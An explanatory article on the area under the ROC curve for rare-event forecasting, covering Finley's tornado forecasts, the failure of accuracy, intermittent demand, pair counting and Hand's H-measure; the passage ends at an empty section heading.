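# The area under the ROC curve for forecasting rare events: threshold independence, class-prior invariance and their limits

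## Forecasting whether a rare event will happen

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a forecast ranks cases in which an event happened above cases in which it did not. Doctors use it to judge models that estimate a patient's risk of disease, meteorologists use it for forecasts of storms and heavy rain, and manufacturers can use it for forecasts of whether a customer will order a part on a given day. It is appealing partly because it doesn't require choosing a cut-off between "yes" and "no", and partly because, under certain conditions, its value stays the same whether the event is common or rare.

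Forecasters of rare events had trouble scoring their work long before the AUC existed. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. Twice a day, from March to May, he declared conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results into one table:

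| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of forecasts that came true, which works out at 96.6% overall. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who said "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have scored 98.2%. Gilbert wrote that Finley's "serious fallacy" was to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare.

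### The two-by-two table and its rates

Any set of yes/no forecasts can be summarized in a table like Finley's. An event is a case in which the outcome being forecast happened, here a district and period with a tornado, and a non-event is a case in which it didn't. Flagging a case means predicting an event. The four cells are hits (28), false alarms (72), misses (23) and correct rejections (2,680). Five ratios of these counts recur throughout the subject, and most have several names because medicine, meteorology and machine learning each coined their own.

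| Quantity | Other names | Formula | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | prevalence, class prior | events ÷ all cases | 51 / 2,803 = 1.8% |
| Hit rate | true positive rate, sensitivity, recall | hits ÷ events | 28 / 51 = 54.9% |
| False-alarm rate | false positive rate, one minus specificity | false alarms ÷ non-events | 72 / 2,752 = 2.6% |
| Precision | positive predictive value, success ratio | hits ÷ flagged cases | 28 / 100 = 28% |
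| Accuracy | fraction correct | (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all cases | 2,708 / 2,803 = 96.6% |

The hit rate uses only the left-hand column of Finley's table and the false-alarm rate only the middle one, so each describes the forecaster's behaviour within a single class. Precision uses the top row, which mixes the two classes. The false-alarm rate is only 2.6%, but it applies to 2,752 tornado-free occasions, so the 72 false alarms outnumber the hits by more than two to one.

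In weather forecasting, the "false alarm ratio" is the share of warnings that turn out wrong, or one minus precision. It is easily confused with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-events for which a warning was given. Finley's false alarm ratio was 72%, while his false-alarm rate was 2.6%. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, cautions against mistaking one for the other. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) is a correction by researchers who had mixed up the terms in their own earlier paper. They surveyed the American Meteorological Society's journals from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 articles using the terms departed from the accepted definitions. The National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* gives the correct formula for the false-alarm rate, but the accompanying description uses observed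 events as the denominator instead of non-events.

The difference between the false alarm ratio and the false-alarm rate matters when reading official figures. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) gives the current US target for tornado warnings as a false alarm ratio of at most 71%. A reader who mistook this for a false-alarm rate would conclude that forecasters are allowed to warn on most of the occasions when no tornado comes.

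### Why accuracy fails

Accuracy is a weighted average of performance on the two classes, and the base rate sets the weights. Writing $\pi$ for the base rate, $H$ for the hit rate and $F$ for the false-alarm rate,

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi H + (1-\pi)(1-F).$$

For Finley the first term comes to 0.010 and the second to 0.956. Everything he achieved in spotting tornadoes contributed one percentage point.

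The formula also shows why a forecaster who never predicts a tornado could beat Finley on accuracy. Flagging an event adds one correct forecast if the event happens and removes one if it doesn't, so it raises expected accuracy only when the event is more likely than not. Of Finley's 100 warnings, 28 came true, so he made 72 − 28 = 44 fewer correct forecasts than if he had said "no tornado" every time. For a rare event, the probability may exceed one half in few cases or none, and accuracy then favours never issuing a warning.

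Discarding warnings at random can also raise accuracy. Stephenson considers a case where Finley tosses a coin after each tornado forecast and keeps roughly half of them, leaving 14 hits and 37 false alarms. The hit rate falls by half, to 27.5%, but accuracy rises to 97.4%.

Accuracy can also be high when a forecaster gets every warning wrong and misses every event. Errors can never outnumber events and warnings combined, so if all 100 of Finley's warnings had been wrong and he had missed all 51 tornadoes, his accuracy would still have been 94.6%. Stephenson, Casati and Wilson (2004), in *Verification of Rare Extreme Events*, give the general result that if the ratio of warnings to events stays fixed, accuracy approaches 100% as the base rate approaches zero, regardless of the hit rate. They call accuracy "pretty useless" for rare events.

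Accuracy is less misleading when events are more common. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a meteorological body that maintains a guide to scoring forecasts, uses an invented year of rain forecasts with 105 wet days and 260 dry ones. The forecasts are 83% accurate, so accuracy correctly ranks them above predicting a dry day every time, which would be 71% accurate.

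Finley's forecasts did contain information. If he had scattered his 100 warnings at random, he could have expected 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8 hits, and he had 28. Later in 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a score that reflects this: the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which for Finley is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. Saying "no tornado" every time scores zero, since both rates are zero, and so does saying "tornado" every time, since both are one. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are also the two axes of the ROC curve.

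### Scores, thresholds and probabilities

Finley published only a verdict, favourable or unfavourable. Most modern forecasting systems first give each case a score, a number that is higher when an event looks more likely. The score need not be a probability. Someone then flags every case that scores above a chosen threshold.

Stephenson and his co-authors illustrate the conversion of probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts with a list of nine probabilities. Three are 0.5 or higher, three are 0.3 or 0.4, and the rest are lower. A threshold of 0.45 gives three predicted events, while 0.25 gives six. Lowering the threshold makes the forecaster readier to predict an event without adding to what the forecaster knows, but it may change the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms.

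Human forecasters also shift their thresholds. Bewley and colleagues found that US tornado warnings caught a smaller share of tornadoes after 2011, while the false alarm ratio fell slightly. They could not establish the cause, but they cite research suggesting that after that spring's tornadoes, forecasters tried to reduce false alarms and required stronger evidence before issuing a warning. If so, both figures could have changed without any change in the forecasters' skill.

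Even when the score is a probability, it can have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse. Discrimination is the extent to which events receive higher scores than non-events. Calibration, which meteorologists usually call reliability, is the agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the cases given a 10% chance turns out to be an event. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows that calibration can be ruined without changing discrimination, using the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend more extensive surgery when the estimate reaches 10%. Suppose someone divided every estimate by 100. The order of the patients would stay the same, and so would the discrimination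 and the AUC. But no estimate could now exceed 1%, so no woman would reach the threshold for extensive surgery, including those almost certain to have cancer.

Conversely, a forecaster who gave Finley's districts a 1.8% chance of a tornado on every occasion would match the overall frequency but would not help anyone decide where to look for one.

### Intermittent demand

Tornadoes are a dramatic case of a problem that warehouses face daily. Intermittent demand is demand for an item that is zero in many periods, as with a spare part that customers order a few times a year. Forecasters describe how sparse it is with the average demand interval:

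$$\text{average demand interval} = \frac{\text{number of periods}}{\text{number of periods with demand}}.$$

For a single item, the average interval between days with demand is the reciprocal of the base rate. An item with an average interval of 50 days has demand on 2% of days.

*On the categorization of demand patterns* (Syntetos, Boylan and Croston, 2005) sorts items into types by the interval between orders and by how much the order sizes vary. It calls irregular demand "intermittent" if order sizes are fairly steady and "lumpy" if they vary a lot. Both types pose the same problem when forecasting only whether an order will come, because its size does not matter. Demand counts as irregular above an interval of 1.32 periods. An item with orders on three days out of four exceeds that, so calling demand irregular does not mean that orders are rare.

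*Reframing demand forecasting* (Rožanec and Mladenić, 2021) uses three years of daily shipping records from a European supplier to the car industry. The records form 516 series, each for one material and one client. The average demand interval had a mean of 57 days among the 467 intermittent series and 86 days among the 49 lumpy ones. Demand was rare, occurring in just under 6% of cases. That share is higher than a 57-day interval would suggest because a few very slow items raise the mean interval, while most of the days with demand come from the busier items.

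Rožanec and Mladenić split the forecasting task into predicting whether there will be demand and then predicting how much. The first part has the same form as Finley's problem. Each case is one item on one day, and it is an event if demand occurs and a non-event if it does not. A model scores each case beforehand. They judged these scores by the AUC, on the grounds that it is "threshold independent and invariant to a priori class probabilities".

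Such a table depends on the choice of period length and the interpretation of zeros. Counting by month instead of by day merges many empty days into a single period, which raises the base rate even if customers behave the same way. A zero may mean that the shelf was empty or that a clerk failed to enter an order, in which case the day is recorded as a non-event although a customer wanted the item.

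### An example with 10,000 item-days

The later calculations use an example of 10,000 item-days, of which 100 have demand and 9,900 do not. The base rate is 1% and the average demand interval is 100 days. Demand this sparse is realistic. A quarter of the intermittent series in Rožanec and Mladenić's data had intervals longer than 71 days, and the longest was 261 days.

A model gives every item-day a score. Scores for non-events follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and scores for events follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same variance. The two distributions overlap, so some days with demand score lower than some days without it. Real scores rarely fit normal distributions this neatly, but assuming that they do makes it possible to calculate every rate exactly.

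With the threshold at 2, half the events lie above it, and so do 2.3% of the non-events. The expected counts, to the nearest whole day, are:

| | Demand | No demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 225 | 275 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,675 | 9,725 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The hit rate of 50% and false-alarm rate of 2.3% are close to Finley's. Precision is lower, 18% against his 28%, because the base rate is lower. If 1.8% of the item-days had demand, as 1.8% of Finley's cases had tornadoes, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 29%.

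The scores in this example are not probabilities, but anyone who knows the two curves and the base rate can convert them. At a score $s$ the event curve is $e^{2s-2}$ times as high as the non-event curve, and the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 99, so

$$\text{odds of demand at score } s = \frac{1}{99}\,e^{2s-2}.$$

A score of 1, halfway between the two means, leaves the probability at the base rate of 1%. A score of 2 raises it only to about 7%. The probability reaches one half at a score of about 3.3, where a planner who cared only about accuracy would put the threshold. This threshold would catch about ten of the hundred days with demand and raise about five false alarms, for an accuracy of 99.05%, compared with 99% for never expecting an order.

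## How the ROC curve is drawn and what its area measures

Finley's yes-or-no forecasts have one hit rate, 54.9%, and one false-alarm rate, 2.6%, so they form a single point on a chart with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side. A model that scores every case gives a point for each threshold, because each threshold produces its own pair of rates. The ROC curve joins these points in order, from the highest threshold to the lowest.

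### Drawing the curve

Suppose a model scores ten item-days, three with demand and seven without. From the highest score to the lowest, the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, where 1 marks an event. The threshold starts above every score, so the model flags nothing and the hit rate and false-alarm rate are both zero. The threshold then moves down past one case at a time. Each event it passes raises the hit rate by one third and moves the curve up, while each non-event raises the false-alarm rate by one seventh and moves the curve right.

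| Cases flagged | Latest case | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | start |
| 1 | event | 1/3 | 0 | up |
| 2 | non-event | 1/3 | 1/7 | right |
| 3 | event | 2/3 | 1/7 | up |
| 4 | non-event | 2/3 | 2/7 | right |
| 5 | non-event | 2/3 | 3/7 | right |
| 6 | event | 1 | 3/7 | up |
| 7 | non-event | 1 | 4/7 | right |
| 8 | non-event | 1 | 5/7 | right |
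| 9 | non-event | 1 | 6/7 | right |
| 10 | non-event | 1 | 1 | right |

Every ROC curve starts at the bottom left, where the model flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. If the model gives events the highest scores, the curve rises most of the way to the top before it moves far to the right, so the area under it is large.

To measure that area, cut it into vertical strips, one between each point and the next, and treat each strip as a trapezoid. If the points are $(F_0,H_0), (F_1,H_1), \dots$, then

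$$\text{AUC}=\sum_i (F_i-F_{i-1})\,\frac{H_i+H_{i-1}}{2}.$$

A step up has no width, so it adds nothing. Each of the seven steps to the right is 1/7 wide and as high as the curve at that point:

$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac17\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac23+\tfrac23+1+1+1+1\right)=\tfrac{17}{21}\approx 0.81.$$

### Counting pairs

The same area can be calculated without the curve by counting pairs of one event and one non-event. Three events and seven non-events make 21 such pairs. The top-ranked event scores higher than all seven non-events, the next event scores higher than six of them, and the last scores higher than four. The event therefore scores higher in 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 of the 21 pairs, which gives an area of 17/21.

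The two calculations agree because each step to the right belongs to one non-event. The height of the curve at that step is the share of events that the threshold has already passed, which are the events with higher scores than that non-event. Adding up the strips therefore averages this share over all the non-events. The chart can also be divided into a grid of 21 rectangles, with a column for each non-event and a row for each event. A rectangle lies under the curve exactly when its event scores higher than its non-event, which is true of 17 of the rectangles.

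With a very large number of cases, the staircase becomes a smooth curve and the sum becomes an integral. Write $S_1$ for the score of a randomly chosen event, $S_0$ for that of a randomly chosen non-event, and $f_0$ for the density of the non-event scores. At threshold $t$ the hit rate is $P(S_1>t)$, and lowering the threshold slightly widens the area by $f_0(t)\,dt$. So, leaving ties aside,

$$\text{AUC}=\int P(S_1>t)\,f_0(t)\,dt=P(S_1>S_0).$$

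The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, stress that the proof of this assumes nothing about the shape of the score distributions for events and non-events. An AUC of 0.81 doesn't mean that 81% of the forecasts were right, because forecasts can't be counted as right or wrong until someone chooses a threshold for flagging cases.

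Statisticians have counted such pairs since the 1940s. The Mann–Whitney statistic, $U$, is the number of pairs in which the member of one group exceeds the member of the other, and researchers use it to test whether one group tends to have higher values. With $n_1$ events and $n_0$ non-events,

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{U}{n_1 n_0}.$$

Wilcoxon's version of the test gets the same result by ranking the cases from 1 for the lowest score to 10 for the highest. The ranks of the events add up to 10 + 8 + 5 = 23, and subtracting $n_1(n_1+1)/2$, which is 6, gives $U = 17$. A computer can therefore find the AUC of the 10,000 item-days by sorting them once instead of comparing 990,000 pairs. Mason and Graham (2002) used the link between the AUC and $U$ to test whether the areas of weather forecasts differ from what chance would produce.

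### Ties and coarse scales

When an event and a non-event have the same score, the pair counts as half right. If the cases ranked third and fourth in the example, an event and a non-event, had tied, the count would fall from 17 to 16.5 and the AUC to 0.79. Summing the trapezoids under the curve gives the same AUC. The threshold passes both tied cases at once, so the curve moves diagonally and cuts off a triangle with half the area of one pair.

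Ties matter most when the scale is coarse. Hanley and McNeil use the ratings that one reader gave to brain scans from 109 patients, 58 of them normal and 51 abnormal:

| Rating | Normal | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely normal | 33 | 3 |
| Probably normal | 6 | 2 |
| Questionable | 6 | 2 |
| Probably abnormal | 11 | 11 |
| Definitely abnormal | 2 | 33 |

There are 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs. The reader ordered 2,487 correctly and 161 incorrectly, and rated both scans the same in the other 310. If each tie counts as half a correct pair, the AUC is (2,487 + 155) / 2,958 = 0.893. Hanley and McNeil got the same figure by adding the areas of the trapezoids under the ROC curve.

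They also fitted a smooth curve, assuming that the reader's underlying degree of suspicion was normally distributed in each group, and the area under it was 0.911. Straight lines between a few points run below a curve that bulges upwards, so they regard 0.893 as a slight underestimate. Bob Glahn of the US National Weather Service objects to applying this correction everywhere. He argues in *Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification* (2004) that if a forecasting system can issue only a few fixed probabilities, there is nothing between its points to underestimate. He is right about such systems, but a five-point rating plausibly does hide finer shades of opinion. If a model's scores hardly ever tie, the points lie so close together that it makes little difference whether they are joined by straight lines or a smooth curve.

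### What 0.5 and 1 mean

An AUC of 1 means every event scores higher than every non-event, so the curve goes straight up the left side and then along the top. Random scores produce a curve close to the diagonal and have an expected AUC of 0.5, because an event is as likely to score below a non-event as above it. A forecaster who gives every district the same 1.8% chance of a tornado gets exactly 0.5, since every pair is a tie.

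On the diagonal, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, so a warning is as likely before a non-event as before an event. Mason (1999), in *Integrated verification procedures for forecasts and warnings*, uses Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence changes a probability, to show that such a warning does not change the odds of the event.

When the AUC is below 0.5, non-events tend to get higher scores than events, and reversing the scores turns an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7. Some meteorologists conclude that an AUC below 0.5 shows as much skill as one the same distance above it. Glahn objects that this works for someone developing a model, who can still change the labels, but not for someone judging forecasts that users have already received.

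Because random scores get 0.5, many people prefer to stretch the scale so that they get zero. The result is the Gini coefficient:

$$G=2\,\text{AUC}-1.$$

The Gini coefficient equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In the ten-forecast example, that is 17/21 − 4/21, or 0.62. Lenders use it to judge credit scores, and meteorologists call it the ROC skill score. Economists also use the name "Gini coefficient" for a measure of income inequality.

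### Scores with normal distributions

When the scores of events and non-events both follow normal distributions, the AUC has a simple formula. Let the means be $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$. Draw one event and one non-event at random and subtract the second score from the first. The difference is also normal, with mean $\mu_1-\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2$. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

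$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. With equal variances, and the means $d$ standard deviations apart, this becomes $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$.

In the example of 10,000 item-days, $d$ is 2, so the AUC is $\Phi(1.41)=0.92$. The 100 days with demand and 9,900 without form 990,000 pairs, of which about 912,000 should be in the right order and 78,000 in the wrong order.

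| Distance between means, in standard deviations | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.998 |

Moving the means from one standard deviation apart to two adds 0.16 to the AUC, but moving them from three to four adds less than 0.02. Marzban (2004), in *The ROC Curve and the Area under It as Performance Measures*, explains that this flattening is why high AUCs cluster together in practice. In one of his examples, forecasts of cloud ceiling and visibility at airports all had AUCs between 0.990 and 0.996, although they differed in other respects. He concludes that the AUC distinguishes good models from bad ones well, but not good models from each other. He adds that choosing between models may still be possible, because the sampling error also shrinks as the AUC approaches 1.

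Real forecasts can fit the formula closely. Mason analysed rain forecasts for Canberra, issued in the morning for the afternoon. It rained on 82 of the 364 occasions. He stepped the threshold through the probabilities the forecasters had used. Predicting rain at a stated chance of 10% or more gave a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 51%. At 30% or more the rates were 62% and 15%, and at 50% or more they were 28% and 4%. The normal distributions he fitted to these points have means 1.23 standard deviations apart and slightly unequal spreads. The formula then gives an AUC of 0.82, as does adding up the areas of trapezoids under the actual points.

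### Changing the scores but not their order

The AUC depends only on which score in each pair is higher, so any change that keeps all the cases in the same order leaves it the same. If $g$ is a strictly increasing function, then $g(S_1)>g(S_0)$ exactly when $S_1>S_0$. Doubling the scores, taking their logarithms if they are positive, or replacing each with its rank therefore doesn't change the AUC. The formula that turns the item-day scores into probabilities is also strictly increasing, so the probabilities have the same AUC of 0.92.

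This is why dividing all of the ovarian tumour model's estimates by 100 would not change its AUC. A forecaster whose probabilities are all ten times too high also keeps the same AUC, as long as they stay below 100%. If some correct probabilities exceed 10% and the forecaster caps the inflated values at 100%, those cases tie and the AUC may change. The scaling must also be the same for every case, because multiplying one item's scores by ten and leaving another's alone can change how their days rank against each other.

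Meteorologists disagree about whether it is good that the ROC area is unaffected by such exaggeration. Mason recommends ROC methods partly because they assess forecasting skill separately from the ability to communicate it in well-calibrated probabilities. Glahn calls the neglect of calibration a "major deficiency", since poorly calibrated forecasts may seem as good as well-calibrated ones. Mason's separation is useful when a developer can correct the probabilities afterwards from past results, which is often possible. Glahn's objection applies to the forecasts as users received them. A user who corrects the bias is relying on the forecaster to keep making the same error.

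Because order-preserving changes leave the area the same, the normal formula can work even when the raw scores are not normal. As Mason points out, it is enough that a single order-preserving change would make both distributions normal. In the item-day example, the probabilities are heavily skewed, with most of them close to zero, but converting them back into the original scores and applying the formula still gives the right area.

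### From radar to machine learning

The ROC curve comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer or a device can tell a signal from background noise. Mason traces the methods to psychologists' studies of human perception, including how well military observers spotted signals on radar screens, and to work on detecting electromagnetic signals. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", where the receiver is the person or equipment receiving the signal. Meteorologists often write "relative operating characteristic" instead.

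In one type of experiment, psychologists present an observer with two stimuli, one with a signal and one with only noise, and ask which is which. Hanley and McNeil credit David Green and John Swets, in a 1966 textbook, with showing that the proportion of correct answers equals the area under the ROC curve. They credit Donald Bamber with recognizing the area's connection to the Mann–Whitney statistic in 1975.

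By the early 1980s radiologists were using ROC curves to compare types of scan, but many judged the curves by eye. Hanley and McNeil explained what the area meant and gave a formula for its standard error, which researchers could use to work out how many patients a study needed. They also showed that a study needs fewer scans if readers rate them one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs. For an area of about 0.9, the 109 individually rated scans in their example gave an estimate about as precise as one from 100 separate pairs, or 200 scans.

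In the same year, the meteorologist Ian Mason (not Simon Mason, of Mason and Graham) applied the method to forecasts of various kinds of weather. He describes his article, in the *Australian Meteorological Magazine*, as the first refereed article on the subject. Glahn also credits him with bringing ROC curves into meteorology, building on a 1973 review by Swets. Glahn considers their arrival possibly second in importance to the general framework for judging forecasts that Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler published in 1987.

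### Bradley's comparison with accuracy

Researchers in machine learning usually compared models by accuracy when Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve in the Evaluation*, made a case for the AUC. He tested six algorithms, two of which he ran in more than one version, for nine variants in all. They included decision trees, which classify a case by asking a series of questions about it, and simple neural networks. He trained and tested every variant on six sets of medical data:

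| Data | Cases | Share of events |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal cervical cells | 117 | 50% |
| Heavy bleeding after heart surgery | 113 | 25% |
| Malignant breast tumours | 683 | 34.5% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 34.9% |
| Heart disease, Cleveland | 297 | 46% |
| Heart disease, Hungary | 261 | 37.5% |

For each data set, Bradley split the cases into ten parts and tested each variant on every part in turn, after training it on the other nine. He measured accuracy at the usual threshold and then varied the threshold, or the relative weight of the two kinds of error, to draw an ROC curve.

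Accuracy and AUC mostly ranked the algorithms alike. The most striking disagreement came from the bleeding data, where a decision tree called C4.5 was 71.7% accurate but had an AUC of 0.487, no better than chance. Predicting normal bleeding for everyone would have been about 75% accurate. Bradley found that simplifying the tree had removed so much of it that it hardly ever predicted heavy bleeding. Two versions of another decision tree were slightly less accurate but ranked patients much better, with AUCs of about 0.70.

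The AUC was also more sensitive to differences between algorithms than accuracy was. Bradley's analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain, showed significant differences in AUC on all six data sets but in accuracy on only five. On the cervical cell data, a perceptron, which is a simple neural network, and one of the decision trees were both 85% accurate, but their AUCs were 0.978 and about 0.88.

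Bradley drew on both experiments and mathematics to list several advantages of the AUC over accuracy. The AUC was more sensitive in these tests, and its standard error fell as the AUC or the number of test cases rose. It indicated how well the scores separated the two classes, and it was low for models that guessed at random or always predicted the same class. It also did not depend on a decision threshold and was "invariant to prior class probabilities". Rožanec and Mladenić gave the last two properties, in almost the same words, as their reasons for using the AUC to evaluate demand forecasts.

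Bradley did not test those two properties in his experiments. The first follows from how the area is calculated. Testing the second would have required varying the share of events within a data set, but he kept it roughly constant when he divided each set into ten parts. He recommended the area only when someone needs a single number or hasn't yet chosen a threshold. For a particular application, he advised fixing the hit rate the user requires and choosing the model with the fewest false alarms at that rate, or fixing the false-alarm rate and choosing the model with the most hits.

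Bradley also did not test rare events. The lowest base rate in his data was 25%, and that figure depended partly on his arbitrary cut-off for heavy bleeding, which included some patients whose doctors had not considered their bleeding excessive. Rožanec and Mladenić's items had demand in just under 6% of cases. At the 1% base rate of the item-day example, Bradley's largest data set would have contained about eight events, too few to put one in each of his ten parts.

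## What it means that the area needs no threshold

Bradley, and later Rožanec and Mladenić, valued the AUC partly because it needs no decision threshold. Ranking the cases and counting the pairs indeed requires no cut-off. But people often go further and conclude that the AUC summarizes how well a forecast will serve its users, whatever thresholds they choose. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued about that conclusion since 2009.

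### An average over false-alarm rates

The AUC still involves thresholds, because it is an average over all of them. Each vertical strip under the curve is as tall as the hit rate at one false-alarm rate, and the widths of the strips add up to 1. If $H(F)$ is the hit rate at the threshold where the false-alarm rate is $F$, then

$$\text{AUC}=\int_0^1 H(F)\,dF.$$

The AUC is therefore the mean hit rate when every false-alarm rate between 0 and 1 counts equally. In the example of 10,000 item-days, the average runs over thresholds like these:

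| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Hit rate | Orders caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 37% | 37 |
| 10% | 990 | 76% | 76 |
| 50% | 4,950 | 98% | 98 |
| 90% | 8,910 | over 99.9% | 100 |

False-alarm rates below 10% contribute 0.06 to the AUC of 0.92, while those above 50% contribute 0.50. More than half of the AUC therefore comes from thresholds at which a planner would flag at least half of all item-days to catch 100 orders.

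Good models differ little at such high false-alarm rates because they all catch nearly everything. But a small difference over a wide range can cancel a large difference over a narrow one. If one model catches 20 percentage points more orders than another at every false-alarm rate below 5%, it gains 0.01 in AUC. The other model can make up that 0.01 by catching 2 points more at every rate above 50%.

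### Two curves with the same area

If one model's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, it has more hits at every false-alarm rate, and the AUC ranks the two correctly for every user. The difficulty comes when the curves cross. Consider two models of the 10,000 item-days:

- Model A gives its highest scores to 50 of the 100 days with demand and scores all the other days at random.
- Model B gives its lowest scores to 4,950 of the 9,900 days without demand and scores all the other days at random.

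Model A's curve rises vertically to a hit rate of 0.5, then runs straight to the top right corner. Model B's curve runs straight from the bottom left corner to a hit rate of 1 at a false-alarm rate of 0.5, then along the top. Each has an area of 0.75 under it, and they cross at a false-alarm rate of one third.

A planner with time to check 50 item-days would find 50 orders with model A but only about one with model B, because the 100 orders are scattered among model B's top 5,050 days. A supplier that must catch every order would prefer model B, which safely rules out 4,950 days. With model A, it would have to prepare for nearly all 10,000.

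Few real models differ this much, but ROC curves often cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out that people usually compare models of similar quality, often successive versions of the same one, so neither is likely to do better at every threshold. He cites a comparison by Provost and colleagues in which one model dominated the rest on only one of ten data sets.

### Hand's objection

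Statisticians already knew that crossing curves could mislead. Hand argued that the AUC has a deeper fault, which concerns the costs of errors.

Suppose a false alarm costs $c$, a missed event costs $1-c$, and correct forecasts cost nothing. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the choice of threshold, so they can be scaled to add up to 1. With $\pi_1$ for the share of events and $\pi_0$ for the share of non-events, the average cost per case is

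$$L=c\,\pi_0F+(1-c)\,\pi_1(1-H).$$

Suppose also that the scores are correct probabilities. Flagging a case with probability $p$ has an expected loss of $c(1-p)$, and not flagging it has an expected loss of $(1-c)p$. Flagging has the lower expected loss whenever $p$ is greater than $c$, so the best threshold is $c$.

People often don't know the costs when they choose a model. A hospital may not know which treatments will be available, and a bank may not know what interest rates will be. Hand therefore averages the lowest achievable cost over many values of $c$, weighting each value by how plausible it is.

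One particular set of weights produces the AUC: the distribution of the model's own probabilities, with density $f=\pi_0f_0+\pi_1f_1$. By Bayes' rule, $c\,f(c)=\pi_1f_1(c)$ and $(1-c)f(c)=\pi_0f_0(c)$. The average cost is then

$$\pi_0\pi_1\int\big[F(c)f_1(c)+(1-H(c))f_0(c)\big]\,dc=2\pi_0\pi_1(1-\text{AUC}).$$

Each of the two terms in the integral is the probability that a random non-event scores above a random event, which is $1-\text{AUC}$.

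A higher AUC means a lower average cost, but the weights in that average differ from model to model. Model A identifies 50 days as certain to have demand and gives each of the other 9,950 a probability of about 0.5%. Its AUC therefore puts 99.5% of the weight on users for whom a missed order costs 198 times as much as a false alarm. For model B, about half of the weight falls on users for whom a missed order costs 49.5 times as much as a false alarm, and the rest on users for whom false alarms cost nothing. The average cost is 0.00495 per item-day for both models, but it is taken over different sets of users.

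Hand calls this incoherent. How bad it is to miss an order depends on the business, and it can't depend on which model the planner is testing. He compares it to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres and then comparing the numbers. In one of his examples, two curves both have an AUC of 0.75, but one implies a probability of about 0.7 that both kinds of error are equally serious, and the other a probability of zero.

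### The H-measure

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, applies the same weights to every model. It averages the lowest achievable cost over a fixed distribution of $c$ and compares the result with $L_{\max}$, the average cost for a model that can't separate events from non-events at all:

$$\text{H-measure}=1-\frac{L}{L_{\max}}.$$

A value of 0.3 means that the model reduces the expected cost by 30%. Hand recommended that researchers choose the distribution from what they know about the problem and also report a version with standard weights so that others can compare results. His standard was the Beta(2,2) distribution, with density $6c(1-c)$, which is highest where the two errors cost the same and falls to zero at the extremes.

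The H-measure and the AUC can rank the same models differently. Hand built two models to predict whether bank customers would turn out good or bad. The first used facts such as age and number of children, and had an AUC of 0.567 and an H-measure of 0.038. The second used housing costs and debts, and had a higher AUC (0.591) but a lower H-measure (0.035). Both models are poor and the differences are small, so the example shows only that the order can change.

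The standard weights proved awkward for rare events. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, report that researchers had written to them about data with event shares of 2.4% and 0.032%. With events that rare, missing all of them does little harm overall unless each miss is much more serious than a false alarm. In card fraud, a false alarm may lead to a phone call, while a missed fraud may cost thousands of dollars. Hand and Anagnostopoulos proposed a Beta($1+\pi_1$, $1+\pi_0$) distribution, which peaks at $c=\pi_1$. At a 1% base rate, the peak corresponds to a miss being 99 times as serious as a false alarm.

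With these revised weights, the H-measure is about 0.50 for model A and 0.01 for model B, although their AUCs are equal. Model B never gives a day more than a 2% chance of demand, so it is useless unless a missed order costs at least about 50 times as much as a false alarm. It becomes the better choice when a missed order costs more than 99 times as much. Model B scores low partly because it is weak and partly because the standard weights cover such a wide range of cost ratios. The weights peak at a ratio of 99 to 1, but about a quarter of the total still falls on users who would rather miss an order than raise a false alarm. For rare events, it is better to follow Hand's advice and choose weights for the problem than to rely on the default.

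### A defence using arbitrary thresholds

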